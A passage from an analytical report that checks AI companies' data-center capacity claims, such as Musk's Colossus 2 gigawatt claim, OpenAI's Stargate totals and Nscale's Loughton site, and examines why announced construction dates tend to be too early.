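Musk's claim that Colossus 2 was the first to reach a gigawatt is also doubtful. Amazon's New Carlisle campus probably passed a gigawatt of facility power in March, at least about two weeks before Colossus 2. Colossus 2 may have been first if we count only the power for computing equipment (IT power). Subtracting Colossus 1 from SpaceX's total for June leaves about 1.06 GW, and New Carlisle didn't pass 1 GW of IT power until about October. Even by that measure, Colossus 2 would have set the record in June rather than January.

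SpaceX repeated the claim in its S-1 but added the word "coherent", calling itself the first company "to deploy a coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". It uses "coherence" to mean tight integration of hardware and software, a definition that does not let outsiders determine whether Amazon's campus qualifies. Legal liability can make a company report its power figures carefully without preventing it from claiming to be first in ways that nobody can test.

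Musk's post also set an ordinary deadline, an upgrade to 1.5 GW in April, which he missed. How badly he missed it depends on what the 1.5 GW figure measured.

| Meaning of "1.5 GW" | Reached | Slip from 30 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power at Colossus 2 | After mid-June 2026 | At least 6 weeks |
| Installed chips at all SpaceX sites | Between July and September 2026 | 2–5 months |
| Installed chips at Colossus 2 alone | Not before October 2026 | At least 5 months |
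| IT power at Colossus 2 | February 2027 (Epoch AI's projection) | About 10 months |

The middle rows rely on EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026), which gives the company's total for 30 September. Subtracting Colossus 1 from that 1.7 GW leaves about 1.36 GW. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said in October that the total would approach 2 GW by the end of that month. If he was right and nearly all of the growth was at Colossus 2, the site may have had 1.5 GW of chips installed in October, well ahead of Epoch's projection. But SpaceX is also bringing capacity online just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, so some of the growth may belong to another site.

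Epoch's date is uncertain because it assumes that SpaceX finishes a third building, whose roof was half complete in June, and supplements the permanent cooling with mobile units. The power supply is also unsettled. Bavto reports that SpaceX agreed with Mississippi regulators in July to phase out all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 and replace them with a permanent plant of about 1.2 GW.

### Could Musk have been right?

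There are several ways to defend the January post, and some are better than others.

Musk might have been counting the capacity of the power plants instead of the computers. SpaceX builds more power and cooling than its chips need, because chips cost far more and it doesn't want them to sit idle. According to Bavto, Musk explained this in August, when he predicted "closer to 10 GW than 5 GW" of computing by the end of 2027 but about 15 GW at the power plants. SpaceX could therefore have a gigawatt of generators well before it has a gigawatt of running chips.

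It didn't exist in January, however. Cleanview reports that Colossus 2 has no utility power and depends entirely on turbines in Southaven. Cleanview estimated that 59 turbines there provided about 1.3 GW of generation in mid-May 2026. In February, the plant had only about 27 turbines with roughly 495 MW. The site's batteries can smooth short swings in demand but can't make up for half a gigawatt of missing generation.

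A second defense of Musk's claim is that cold air removes more heat, so the same coolers can support more chips in January than in July, and an estimate based on a hot summer day would be too low. Epoch had already allowed for winter in its reply. The weather is also irrelevant because, according to SpaceX's own S-1, the site had brought at most 220,000 processors online, and those need about 430 MW at any outside temperature.

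The most plausible defense is that "Gigawatt training cluster" was a name for the design, just as people call a building a 500-room hotel before every room is open. Others in the industry talked about the site the same way. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* had called it a gigawatt datacenter months earlier. The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic* used the phrase "a gigawatt datacenter built in record time" in a heading directly above a report that the site had cooling for about 200 MW.

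The rest of Musk's post counts against this reading. Upgrades normally start from what is already there, so an upgrade to 1.5 GW three months later makes little sense if the gigawatt was the finished design. He also put the gigawatt figure immediately after the word "operational". A reader would have needed to know the site's cooling capacity to suspect that the figure didn't describe what was already running.

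Musk might also have meant both Colossus sites combined. With the second cluster running, they would have had about 830 MW of IT power in January, or 1.16 GW of facility power at a ratio of 1.4. No other reading consistent with the evidence reaches a gigawatt. This one requires including a site the post didn't mention, counting facility power rather than IT power, and assuming that a half-finished cooling system was already cooling the second cluster at full load.

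The gigawatt of capacity did arrive within five months, and few companies have built so much so quickly. Someone planning for late 2026 would have lost little by believing Musk, and would have done much worse by assuming the gigawatt would never be built. But Musk's post described the present, so the later arrival doesn't make it accurate. Anyone who used the post in January to judge which company had the most computing power would have credited Colossus 2 with about three times what it had.

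### Colossus 1 and the 122-day build

Musk's record is better at his first Memphis site, Colossus 1, but it includes a similar episode. On 22 July 2024, he announced on X that training had begun there and described the cluster as having 100,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists only 25,000 H100-equivalents and 35 MW of IT power for 11 August, almost three weeks later. By Epoch's figures, 100,000 chips need 139 MW.

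Training may well have started in July, because a company can begin training on part of a cluster. But if Musk meant that all 100,000 chips were working, his claim was probably wrong, because the site had only about a quarter of the power they needed. The remaining chips could have been in the building without power.

On 2 September 2024, Musk announced on X that the 100,000-chip cluster was online and that the whole job had taken 122 days. Epoch's log is consistent with that speed. It shows construction starting with a new road on 24 April, 131 days before the announcement, so counting from early May would give 122 days. SpaceX repeated the figure in its S-1, where false statements carry more risk than on X.

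The chip count on that day is less certain. Epoch also gives 100,000 for 2 September, but it cites no image or power record for the jump, and its entry may simply repeat what Musk posted that day. xAI would have had to start about 3,400 chips a day to go from 25,000 to 100,000 in 22 days, which is possible if the chips were already installed. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* describes a video that the hardware publication ServeTheHome filmed inside the site when it had roughly 100,000 chips. The video is decent evidence that the chips were there, though xAI restricted what the crew could film, and footage of racks doesn't show how many chips can run at once.

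SpaceX's S-1 compares Colossus 1's 122 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW data center on an empty site. That comparison favors SpaceX, because Colossus 1 reused the shell of an existing factory. The claim that Colossus 2's first cluster was "even faster", at 91 days, depends on a later starting point. Crews were clearing land beside the Colossus 2 building by 28 February 2025, and an image from 8 September still showed turbines that weren't fully connected. Measured from the first work on the land, Colossus 2's first cluster took at least 192 days and perhaps 233, which is still very fast but slower than the 131 days at Colossus 1.

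Later claims about Colossus 1 have held up well. Epoch accepts that 200,000 chips were online by 17 February 2025, roughly when Musk said they would be, and notes that xAI was then reporting jobs on more than 150,000 chips at once. The strongest confirmation came in May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent the entire site and said it had more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips. Moss puts the rent at $1.25 billion a month, which gives Anthropic good reason to check that the chips work.

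A claim that a cluster is running can also stop being true. In September 2025, xAI removed some of the chillers at Colossus 1 before the new cooling towers were ready, and Epoch cut its estimate from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents, a drop of about 24%. Epoch restored the full figure in November. SpaceX's nameplate measure wouldn't have shown the drop, because the chips were still installed.

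### Crusoe's first phase

Crusoe's claim about the Abilene site is harder to fault. On 30 September 2025, the developer announced that the site's first phase was "live", but satellite images suggested that only Building 1, which accounts for 103 of the phase's 206 MW, was finished.

If "live" meant that the whole phase was running, Crusoe claimed twice the capacity that was actually running, and the statement became true about 85 days later, when Epoch AI estimates that Building 2 was fully operational. But "live" could also mean that only part of the phase was running, and Epoch AI notes that Crusoe didn't clearly say that both buildings were complete. Crusoe said Building 2 already had electricity, and it may also have had some working chips.

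Epoch's date for Building 1 is also partly an inference, because it assumes that three months of deliveries were enough to fill the building with 50,000 chips. If installation went more slowly, even the 103 MW figure was too high for the end of September.

An analyst who uses the announcement date as the start date for both Abilene buildings will date Building 2's start almost three months before Epoch estimates it was fully operational. At Abilene or elsewhere, this mistake can make a late building look on time.

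### False, ambiguous or early

These statements were wrong in different ways, so treating them all as lies or all as optimism would be unfair. A claim is false if no ordinary reading of it was true on the day it was made, ambiguous if one reading was true and another wasn't, and merely early if the equipment was mostly in place and the full claim came true within weeks.

| Statement | Running at the time | Verdict |
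|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 is training, with 100,000 chips (July 2024) | About 25,000 H100-equivalents three weeks later | Early by about six weeks, if the September claim was right |
| Colossus 1 has 100,000 chips online (September 2024) | Probably close to that, with little independent evidence | Probably true |
| Abilene's first phase is live (September 2025) | One of two buildings finished | Ambiguous |
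| Colossus 2 is operational (January 2026) | A first cluster of about 110,000 processors | True |
| Colossus 2 is a gigawatt cluster (January 2026) | 335 MW of facility power, or 686 MW at most | False |
| Colossus 1 and 2 provide about 1.0 GW (June 2026, for the end of March) | 1.0 GW installed, about 0.83 GW operational | Ambiguous, but defined in the same document |

Colossus 2 fell well short of a gigawatt in both IT power and facility power. Many other claims about data centers can be excused by the choice between those two measures, but this one can't. Musk may have confused a plan with a result, or repeated a figure from his staff that measured something else, but the claim was wrong whatever he believed.

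When a claim is ambiguous, the safest figure is the smallest capacity that would make it true. For Abilene in September 2025, that was one building, or 103 MW. For Colossus 2 in January, the word "operational" justified only the first cluster's 239 MW. An estimate based on the chillers outside would have given nearly the same number.

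## Deals, totals and changed wording

Outsiders could test Musk's gigawatt claim because he named one site and one size, and wrote that it was operational. Many of the biggest announcements are much less specific. They are agreements to install a certain number of gigawatts of chips, or totals for a whole program, and their terms often change before the deadline, so nobody has to announce a delay. A company can change the target by giving a date for the start instead of the finish, counting a total instead of a single site, moving the capacity to another site, or bringing in a different partner.

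### Gigawatts that only have to start

In September 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia announced a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, and they described the first step in three ways. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the first gigawatt "will be deployed" in the second half of 2026, using Vera Rubin, the chip generation after Blackwell. It also wrote, in the same announcement, that the first phase was "targeted to come online" in that period. Salian wrote on Nvidia's blog, in *NVIDIA, OpenAI Announce ‘the Biggest AI Infrastructure Deployment in History’*, that the first gigawatt of systems would "generate their first tokens" (the pieces of text a model produces) by then.

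OpenAI's agreement with the chipmaker AMD, announced two weeks later, covers 6 GW. OpenAI (2025) gave a date only for the start of the first gigawatt. In July 2026, AMD wrote that OpenAI expected to begin bringing Helios, AMD's new rack of chips, online in the second half of the year, with deployments speeding up through 2027. AMD called this the first phase of the 6 GW but didn't give its size, so the schedule no longer included the 1 GW figure.

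| Date | Deal | Wording | Least that would meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | OpenAI and Nvidia | First gigawatt "will be deployed" in the second half of 2026 | 1 GW installed by 31 December |
| September 2025 | OpenAI and Nvidia, on Nvidia's blog | First gigawatt will "generate their first tokens" in the same period | On a loose reading, one working system |
| October 2025 | OpenAI and AMD | 1 GW deployment "starting" in the second half of 2026 | One working rack |
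| July 2026 | OpenAI and AMD | "Begin bringing Helios online" in the second half of 2026 | One working rack, with no stated size to follow |

A start date is very easy to meet. If a Helios rack draws 200 kilowatts, somewhat more than a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips, one rack is 0.02% of a gigawatt. Switching on that one rack by 31 December would meet the target, and the other 99.98% has no deadline. OpenAI may have had working racks before the period began, since AMD wrote in July that OpenAI had had access to Helios systems "for several months" to prepare its software.

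The date carries some information, because Helios was a new product and a long delay in making it would have meant missing the deadline. "Starting in the second half of 2026" was a reasonable forecast of when AMD's new chips would be ready, but a very poor guide to how much computing OpenAI would have.

As of early December 2026, there doesn't seem to be a public figure for how much of either gigawatt is running. AMD's racks have only recently begun to arrive. The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026) reported in July that shipments would start by the end of the third quarter. In early November, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told investors that deployments would rise significantly in the fourth quarter, according to Sina's *AMD苏姿丰：Helios机架已落地五大AI巨头 第四季度将启动交付放量* (2026). According to that article's headline, five large AI companies had racks by then.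 At 200 kilowatts per rack, OpenAI alone would need 5,000 racks for its gigawatt. It very probably won't have them by the end of the year, though the first few megawatts may well be running.

The first detailed supply contract under the AMD deal also points to a later date. TensorWave, a neocloud that runs only AMD chips, agreed in November 2026 to supply OpenAI with 457 MW. Dina (2026) reports in *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* that the first part should come online in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. OpenAI's other partners for its AMD chips may be faster, but if the first gigawatt includes all of TensorWave's 457 MW, it won't be complete until early 2028.

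The deadline for Nvidia's gigawatt is harder to judge. By November, OpenAI probably had more than a gigawatt of facility power at Abilene, but at least the first two buildings there use Blackwell chips, and the letter of intent was for Vera Rubin. Oracle's large new sites for OpenAI aren't expected to get their first deliveries until 2027. A full gigawatt of Rubin systems in 2026 would therefore have to come from other suppliers, within months of the chip's release. OpenAI and Nvidia will probably miss their date if "deployed" meant the whole gigawatt, but a few racks would be enough to meet it if "deployed" meant only producing the first tokens.

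Outsiders may eventually get a completion date from AMD's filings. AMD granted OpenAI warrants (rights to buy shares) for up to 160 million shares, which vest in stages, the first with the initial 1 GW deployment. AMD is a listed company, so it should disclose when that stage vests. But vesting also depends on AMD's share price, so it could come well after the gigawatt is running.

### Stargate's 10 GW

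A total is even harder to check, because there is no single building for a satellite to photograph. OpenAI says Stargate committed to 10 GW of US capacity when the program launched in January 2025. In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced five more sites, which brought the total to nearly 7 GW, and wrote that Stargate was "ahead of schedule" to secure the full 10 GW by the end of 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) gave the deadline as 2029 and announced that the company had already passed 10 GW.

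By then OpenAI had almost certainly missed the earlier deadline. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, OpenAI had contracted 3 of the 10 GW in the previous 90 days:

- Late April 2026: about 10 GW
- Late January 2026: 10 − 3 = about 7 GW

The total in late January was therefore about the same as in September, and OpenAI reached 10 GW between one and four months after the end of 2025. This assumes that the April total was close to 10 GW, since OpenAI wrote only that it had passed that figure. The April total would have had to be about 13 GW for OpenAI to have met the 2025 deadline. OpenAI missed that deadline by a few months and met another one years early, and it mentioned only the one it met.

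Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) shows that the 10 GW also consists of signed contracts. A week earlier, Oracle had put Abilene's running capacity at 200 MW, 2% of the 10 GW.

The total also covers more than it used to. Bloomberg says Stargate is now a "catchall brand" for all of OpenAI's data center plans. OpenAI added 3 GW in early 2026, including 2 GW from Amazon, which MEED doesn't list among Stargate's founding partners. Without Amazon, the April total would have been about 8 GW.

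A single lease can change a total like this substantially. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's SB Energy, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026), published the same day, gave 8 GW for what appears to be the same site, with a first phase of 4.25 GW. Depending on which figure OpenAI counts, the lease could add between 43% and 100% of Stargate's original target, years before most of the campus could be running.

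OpenAI's spending plans, by contrast, shrank. The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity* reports that the company had promised $1.4 trillion of infrastructure and now forecasts about $600 billion, a cut of about 57%. The gigawatt figures alone would not have shown this cut.

### The Abilene expansion

In March 2026, OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to add about 600 MW at Abilene, beyond the eight buildings already under way. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* explains that the companies had never finalized the lease, so the expansion wasn't part of the committed 1.2 GW. Most coverage blamed failed financing talks and a winter outage that disrupted cooling, but The Information said the "real reason" was that the expansion wouldn't have power for about a year. OpenAI's Sachin Katti said the company had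 "considered expanding it further" but chose to put the capacity elsewhere.

Oracle called the reports about the expansion "false and incorrect". The next day it wrote that Abilene "remains on schedule" and that none of the planned capacity there was late, but it was defending the schedule for the original eight buildings, not the expansion. But that same month, Crusoe moved the date for those eight buildings from mid-2026 to the end of the year.

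Crusoe began looking for another tenant for the 600 MW. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia paid a $150 million deposit to hold the space and approached Meta about leasing it, partly to keep AMD's chips out. A site can therefore be built roughly as planned while the company that first wanted it gets none of its capacity.

### New partners in Norway and Britain

OpenAI had given a firmer target for Norway in July 2025. *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a 230 MW campus in Narvik, which the neocloud Nscale would design and build, with a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. OpenAI itself promised very little, writing that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", or early customer.

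Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's talks with Nscale had ended without an agreement and that Microsoft would rent 30,000 more chips at the Stargate Norway campus. The rental starts in 2027, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. OpenAI told ITPro that it was "moving ahead with our plans in Norway" and would get computing there through Microsoft. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* gives lower cost as the reason.

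The target of 100,000 chips by the end of 2026 looks out of reach. In October, Dina (2026), in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*, cited a Bloomberg report that Nscale's flagship Norwegian site was six months behind, with 6.4 MW running out of a planned 30 MW. Nscale already had a smaller data center in Norway before Narvik, so the figure may not be for the same campus. If it is, the original plan's ratio gives a rough chip count:

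- Planned power per chip: 230 MW ÷ 100,000 = 2.3 kilowatts
- Chips that 6.4 MW can support: 6.4 MW ÷ 2.3 kilowatts = about 2,800

That would be about 3% of the target. Even so, nobody has declared Stargate Norway late. OpenAI seems to have stopped using the name, and Microsoft did not make the original promise.

OpenAI could hardly miss the deadline for its British project, because it had promised only to explore using the chips. In September 2025, Nscale (2025) announced that OpenAI would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. OpenAI paused the project nine days after that quarter ended, but described its plans in almost the same words. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company wrote that it would "continue to explore Stargate UK" and go ahead when regulation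 and energy costs allowed.

Stargate UAE, which OpenAI launched a few months before the Norwegian project, was to begin with 200 MW. It isn't clear whether that first phase is running, so its deadline can't be counted as met or missed.

### Loughton's grid connection

Nscale set a clear date for its site at Loughton, northeast of London, but went almost two years without plainly announcing a delay. In January 2025, Nscale (2025) wrote that the site was "scheduled to be live in Q4 2026" with 50 MW of capacity, expandable to 90 MW. In September 2025, when Microsoft joined as the main customer, Nscale announced that the site would house 23,040 Nvidia chips "delivered in Q1 of 2027". Nscale didn't mention the earlier date or call the new one a delay.

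| When | Milestone | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Site live | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| September 2025 | Chips delivered | First quarter of 2027 |
| July 2026 | Site open | 2027, but without grid power in time |
| October 2026 | Grid connection | The 2030s |

The change in September moved the date by up to three months and replaced the milestone of a live site with an easier one, delivered chips. Eastern Eye reported that the date had moved so that Nscale could get the latest Nvidia processors. But according to Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, people still expected the site to be operational in 2026, the old date, when Nscale made new board appointments that March.

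Over the same period, Nscale's chip figure for the site fell from "up to 45,000" to 23,040, probably because the first figure covers the full 90 MW site and the second only the initial 50 MW. At the 1.9 to 2 kilowatts per processor implied by SpaceX's figures for similar chips, 45,000 would need about 86 MW and 23,040 about 46 MW.

The main problem was power. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on* reported that the 90 MW grid connection wouldn't arrive in time for a 2027 opening. Sifted reported that Nscale was discussing fuel cells with Bloom Energy. In October, news came that the connection wouldn't be ready until the 2030s and that Microsoft had withdrawn. Ingham writes that the electricity had been due by the end of 2026, so even the original schedule left little time between getting power and opening.

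If Loughton waits for the grid, it will be at least three years later than first announced. Nscale may not have been careless when it set the date in January 2025, because the rush for grid capacity was just beginning. Ingham cites figures from the energy regulator, Ofgem, showing that offers of grid capacity to new users rose from 41 GW to 125 GW between November 2024 and June 2025, with data centers accounting for at least 80 GW. But Nscale's date was only as reliable as the schedule of the organization providing the grid connection, and its January announcement didn't mention that dependence.

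Microsoft declined to comment, and the reports don't give its reason for leaving. Its wider British pledge of $30 billion between 2025 and 2028 doesn't depend on Loughton, so Microsoft could still meet that total even if the promised supercomputer never opens there. Nscale told the BBC that it remained committed to Loughton and was looking at other power sources and British sites. It called the problem an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" and said its other contracts weren't affected. Nscale was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and Microsoft and Anthropic accounted for about 85% of its contracts, so it had a strong interest in presenting the problem as limited to one site.

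### Whether moving capacity is sound planning

The companies reply that moving capacity to better sites is good management, and in some cases they are probably right. OpenAI needs a certain amount of computing and has little reason to care which campus provides it. Chips also improve quickly. An Abilene expansion designed for Blackwell would have been a generation old when it opened, and Tom's Hardware puts the cost of producing a token on Rubin, Blackwell's successor, at about a tenth of Blackwell's.

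The move may not have delayed OpenAI much either. The expansion wouldn't have had power until about March 2027, and Oracle expects to begin deliveries at its new sites in Michigan and elsewhere during 2027. If the 600 MW went to those sites, OpenAI could get it at about the same time and with better chips.

The argument is weaker for Europe. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's pause in Britain came as it was limiting its spending before a planned share sale, and Semafor also linked the pause to a change in investment strategy. The pause was therefore at least partly a cut. In Norway, renting through Microsoft may well be cheaper for OpenAI, but the chips Microsoft added in April won't start arriving until 2027.

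A company can also miss a deadline by changing its plans for sensible reasons. To show that it hadn't missed the deadline, it would need to name replacement capacity of the same size, due by the original date. Neither OpenAI nor Nscale appears to have done so for Narvik, Stargate UK or Loughton. A count of late projects should therefore keep all three and mark them as withdrawn or changed.

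## Why announced dates tend to be early

Some companies meet their announced dates, as Meta did when it brought Prometheus online, but dates that turn out to be wrong are nearly always too early. The difficulty of predicting how long a cluster will take to build doesn't explain this by itself, because it would make early finishes about as common as late ones.

There are five main explanations. Companies may honestly underestimate the work, or they may understate it on purpose to win money and approval. They may announce early so that customers don't go to a rival. Customers may pick the builders who promise the earliest dates. Or the whole industry may be waiting for the same scarce equipment and grid connections. The difference matters because a company that understates the work on purpose has a more realistic schedule it could reveal, but one that believes its own date does not.

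### Honest optimism

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, the belief that your own project will go to plan even though you know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested it on 37 psychology students finishing their theses at a Canadian university. An interviewer phoned the students and asked when they would submit, and what their best-case and worst-case dates were. The course coordinator then recorded when each thesis arrived.

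| Prediction | Average days predicted | Students who submitted by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, 64% longer than their best estimate. Even that average is too low, because it leaves out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later. But the predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so students who gave later dates usually did finish later.

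In further experiments, students thought aloud while making predictions. They mostly described how the work would unfold and seldom mentioned how long earlier tasks had taken. They tended to blame past delays on outside, temporary causes. The bias disappeared when the researchers had students connect their past experience to the new prediction. People who predicted when someone else would finish expected the work to take longer than it did.

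AI companies explain their delays much as the students did. Core Scientific blamed the weather, DataOne blamed late supplies, and CoreWeave described "temporary delays" at one developer. These explanations may all be true, but a builder who treats every delay as a one-off won't allow time for the next one. A company would also have reason to give investors these explanations even if it didn't believe them.

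Writing a thesis is very different from building a gigawatt campus, but researchers have also found that people underestimate how long personal, academic and work-related tasks will take, according to *Backward planning*. The closest match to building a campus is a 1970 study, cited by Buehler and colleagues, in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls at power stations would take. Working in a team doesn't seem to help. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) describes two studies of business students in which groups were even more optimistic than individuals.

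Honest optimism is also hard to separate from salesmanship. In a later experiment, people who predicted anonymously weren't overly optimistic, which suggests that some of the bias comes from wanting to impress the listener.

### Understating the work on purpose

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has made the best-known case that planners deliberately underestimate costs. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine out of ten cost more than estimated, and the average overrun for all the projects was 28%. They argued that if the errors were honest, some estimates would be too high and others too low, and the errors would shrink as forecasters gained experience. They found no improvement over about 70 years, and concluded that planners were lying to get projects approved.

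That conclusion doesn't follow from the pattern alone. The planning fallacy is an honest error, and it also leads people to consistently underestimate how long work will take, even after they have done similar work. The students who predicted when they would finish their theses had no funding to win. Flyvbjerg's later work gives weight to both explanations.

He has since built a much larger database. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner report on more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. They found that 47.9% came in on budget, 8.5% were both on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. The 8.5% sounds like a rate of punctuality, but it requires a project to succeed on cost as well. The figures only set limits for punctuality alone:

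- On budget but late: 47.9% − 8.5% = 39.4%
- On time, at most: 100% − 39.4% = 60.6%
- On time, at least: 8.5%

SynMax found that about half of data center capacity was on time, which falls within this range. Flyvbjerg's headline numbers therefore can't show whether data centers are more or less likely to be on time than other large projects.

Critics also dispute how Flyvbjerg measures overruns. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era*, objected that he starts from early estimates, made before the design is settled. Overruns look smaller when measured from the construction contract, partly because clients change what they want after the early estimate. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues replied that the early estimate is the right baseline because officials use it to decide whether to build. That baseline suits anyone deciding how far to trust an announcement,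 but a gap measured from it is weak evidence about anyone's honesty. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also doubted that his sample was representative, and outsiders can't settle that question because the full database isn't public.

### Announcing early to hold customers

Computer companies often announce products long before they can ship them, and economists have studied another motive for doing so, which is to keep customers from buying a rival's product. In the 1960s, Control Data sold the fastest computer in the world. IBM announced a rival machine in 1964 and delivered the first one about three years later. Control Data sued, alleging that IBM had used a computer that existed only on paper to stop customers from buying Control Data's, and IBM settled in 1973.

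In the model in *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986), a technology is worth more to each user when more people use it. Some customers who hear about a coming product wait for it instead of buying the existing one, and each customer who waits makes the existing product less attractive to the next. An announcement can therefore determine which product wins the market before the new one ships. *Truth or Consequences* (Bayus, Jain and Rao, 2001) studied software announcements from 1985 to 1995 and concluded that some companies had deliberately announced products early to discourage competitors.

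This motive applies only partly to AI clusters. Meta and SpaceX build mostly for their own models, and a rival that hears about a new gigawatt cluster is more likely to speed up its own than to cancel it. The motive is stronger for neoclouds, which compete for a few very large customers who want chips soon.

Investors are probably a more important audience. The Oxford Smith School white paper found that markets for copper, transformers and electrical steel respond to announced data centers rather than to finished ones. Announcements also help companies that are about to sell shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale* noted that the agreement came weeks before Nscale's planned US listing. By early September 2026, Nscale was telling investors that its contracts totaled about $103 billion, roughly double the figure reported a month earlier, according to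 The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026). The building at the center of the Anthropic deal isn't due to start operating until the end of 2027, according to ITPro's *Reports*. A company can therefore gain a lot from a date long before anyone can check it, though none of this shows that Nscale chose a date it didn't believe.

### Choosing the earliest promise

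Announced dates could be too early even if every builder gave an honest, unbiased estimate. Suppose five builders bid for a project that would take each of them the same time. Each estimate is as likely to be early as late, with a typical error (standard deviation) of three months. If the customer picks the earliest date, that date will be about three and a half months too early on average:

- Expected earliest of five estimates: 1.16 standard deviations below the true time
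- Average error of the winning date: 1.16 × 3 months = about 3.5 months

Some evidence fits this explanation. Nebius chose DataOne for its flagship New Jersey campus, although DataOne had never built a data center in the US and promised the first 50 MW in half the usual time or less. The Financial Times found that AI companies in a hurry had relied on inexperienced suppliers without fully checking whether their projects were feasible or funded. Microsoft and Google both turned down the Nscale capacity that Anthropic later took. They may have objected to the price rather than the schedule, but if they doubted the schedule, the capacity went to the customer with the fewest doubts about it.

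Press coverage also favors ambitious dates, but this can't explain most of the lateness, because half of the capacity on SynMax's list of 168 projects was late and many of those projects were little known. A proper test would compare winning bids with losing ones, which are private.

### Shortages everyone shares

Shortages of grid power, gas turbines, permits and skilled workers make clusters take longer to build, but they alone don't explain why announced dates are too early. A builder who knows that a turbine takes three years to arrive can allow for that in the schedule.

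CoreWeave's executives knew about the company's main shortage when they raised its revenue forecast for the year on an August 2025 call with investors. Raymond Masaitis's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), a shareholder lawsuit against CoreWeave, quotes the chief executive, Michael Intrator, saying on that call that powered shells were "the choke point". In September, another executive said the shortage was "honestly worsening", but the company left the forecast unchanged.

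A shortage is a better excuse for missing a date if it got worse after the company set that date. Britain's queue for grid capacity roughly tripled in the months around Nscale's announcement for Loughton. Shortages may also explain why Epoch AI, which had nothing to gain from optimism, projected dates that were too early for the first gigawatt sites. But Epoch relied partly on company schedules, so its projections may reflect some of the companies' optimism.

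### The Aurora supercomputer

The Aurora supercomputer, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is a useful comparison because its owner, the US government, had no shares to sell. In April 2015 the Department of Energy announced that Intel would deliver it in 2018 with a peak speed of 180 petaflops (180 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2015 | Plan for 180 petaflops in 2018 |
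| 2017 | New plan for at least 1,000 petaflops (1 exaflop) in 2021 |
| June 2023 | Crews finish installing the processors |
| November 2023 | Part of the machine reaches 585 petaflops in a standard speed test |
| May 2024 | The machine passes 1 exaflop |
| January 2025 | Researchers around the world get access |

The Aurora supercomputer was originally due in 2018 with a speed of 180 petaflops, but it first exceeded that speed in a published test almost five years after the end of 2018. The revised plan was for an exaflop in 2021, which Aurora reached about two years and four months after the end of that year. Chip problems were the main cause of the delays. Intel canceled the processor in the original design, and its replacement had manufacturing problems.

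The 2017 revision also made the first delay hard to see. A year before the original machine was due, the government replaced it with a plan for one more than five times as fast. Anyone who looked only at the new plan would not have known about the earlier deadline.

In 2021 Intel warned investors of a charge of about $300 million in its federal business, which analysts linked to Aurora. Intel would have had little reason to risk such a charge if it had known it would miss the date, so the Aurora date looks more like honest optimism than deceit.

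Aurora is an extreme case, however. Frontier, a similar government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was due in 2021 and passed an exaflop in May 2022, about five months late. Most AI clusters use chips already in mass production, which removes Aurora's biggest risk. The closest parallels to Aurora are OpenAI's agreements for chips that Nvidia and AMD had not yet released.

### Why forecasts are legally safer than facts

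US securities law makes an early date cheaper than a false claim about the present. Skadden (2026), a law firm, describes missed or lowered guidance as a common trigger for shareholder lawsuits. To limit such suits, Congress created a "safe harbor" for forecasts in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. A listed company is protected if either of these is true:

- It identifies the statement as a forecast and gives meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong.
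- The investors suing can't prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading.

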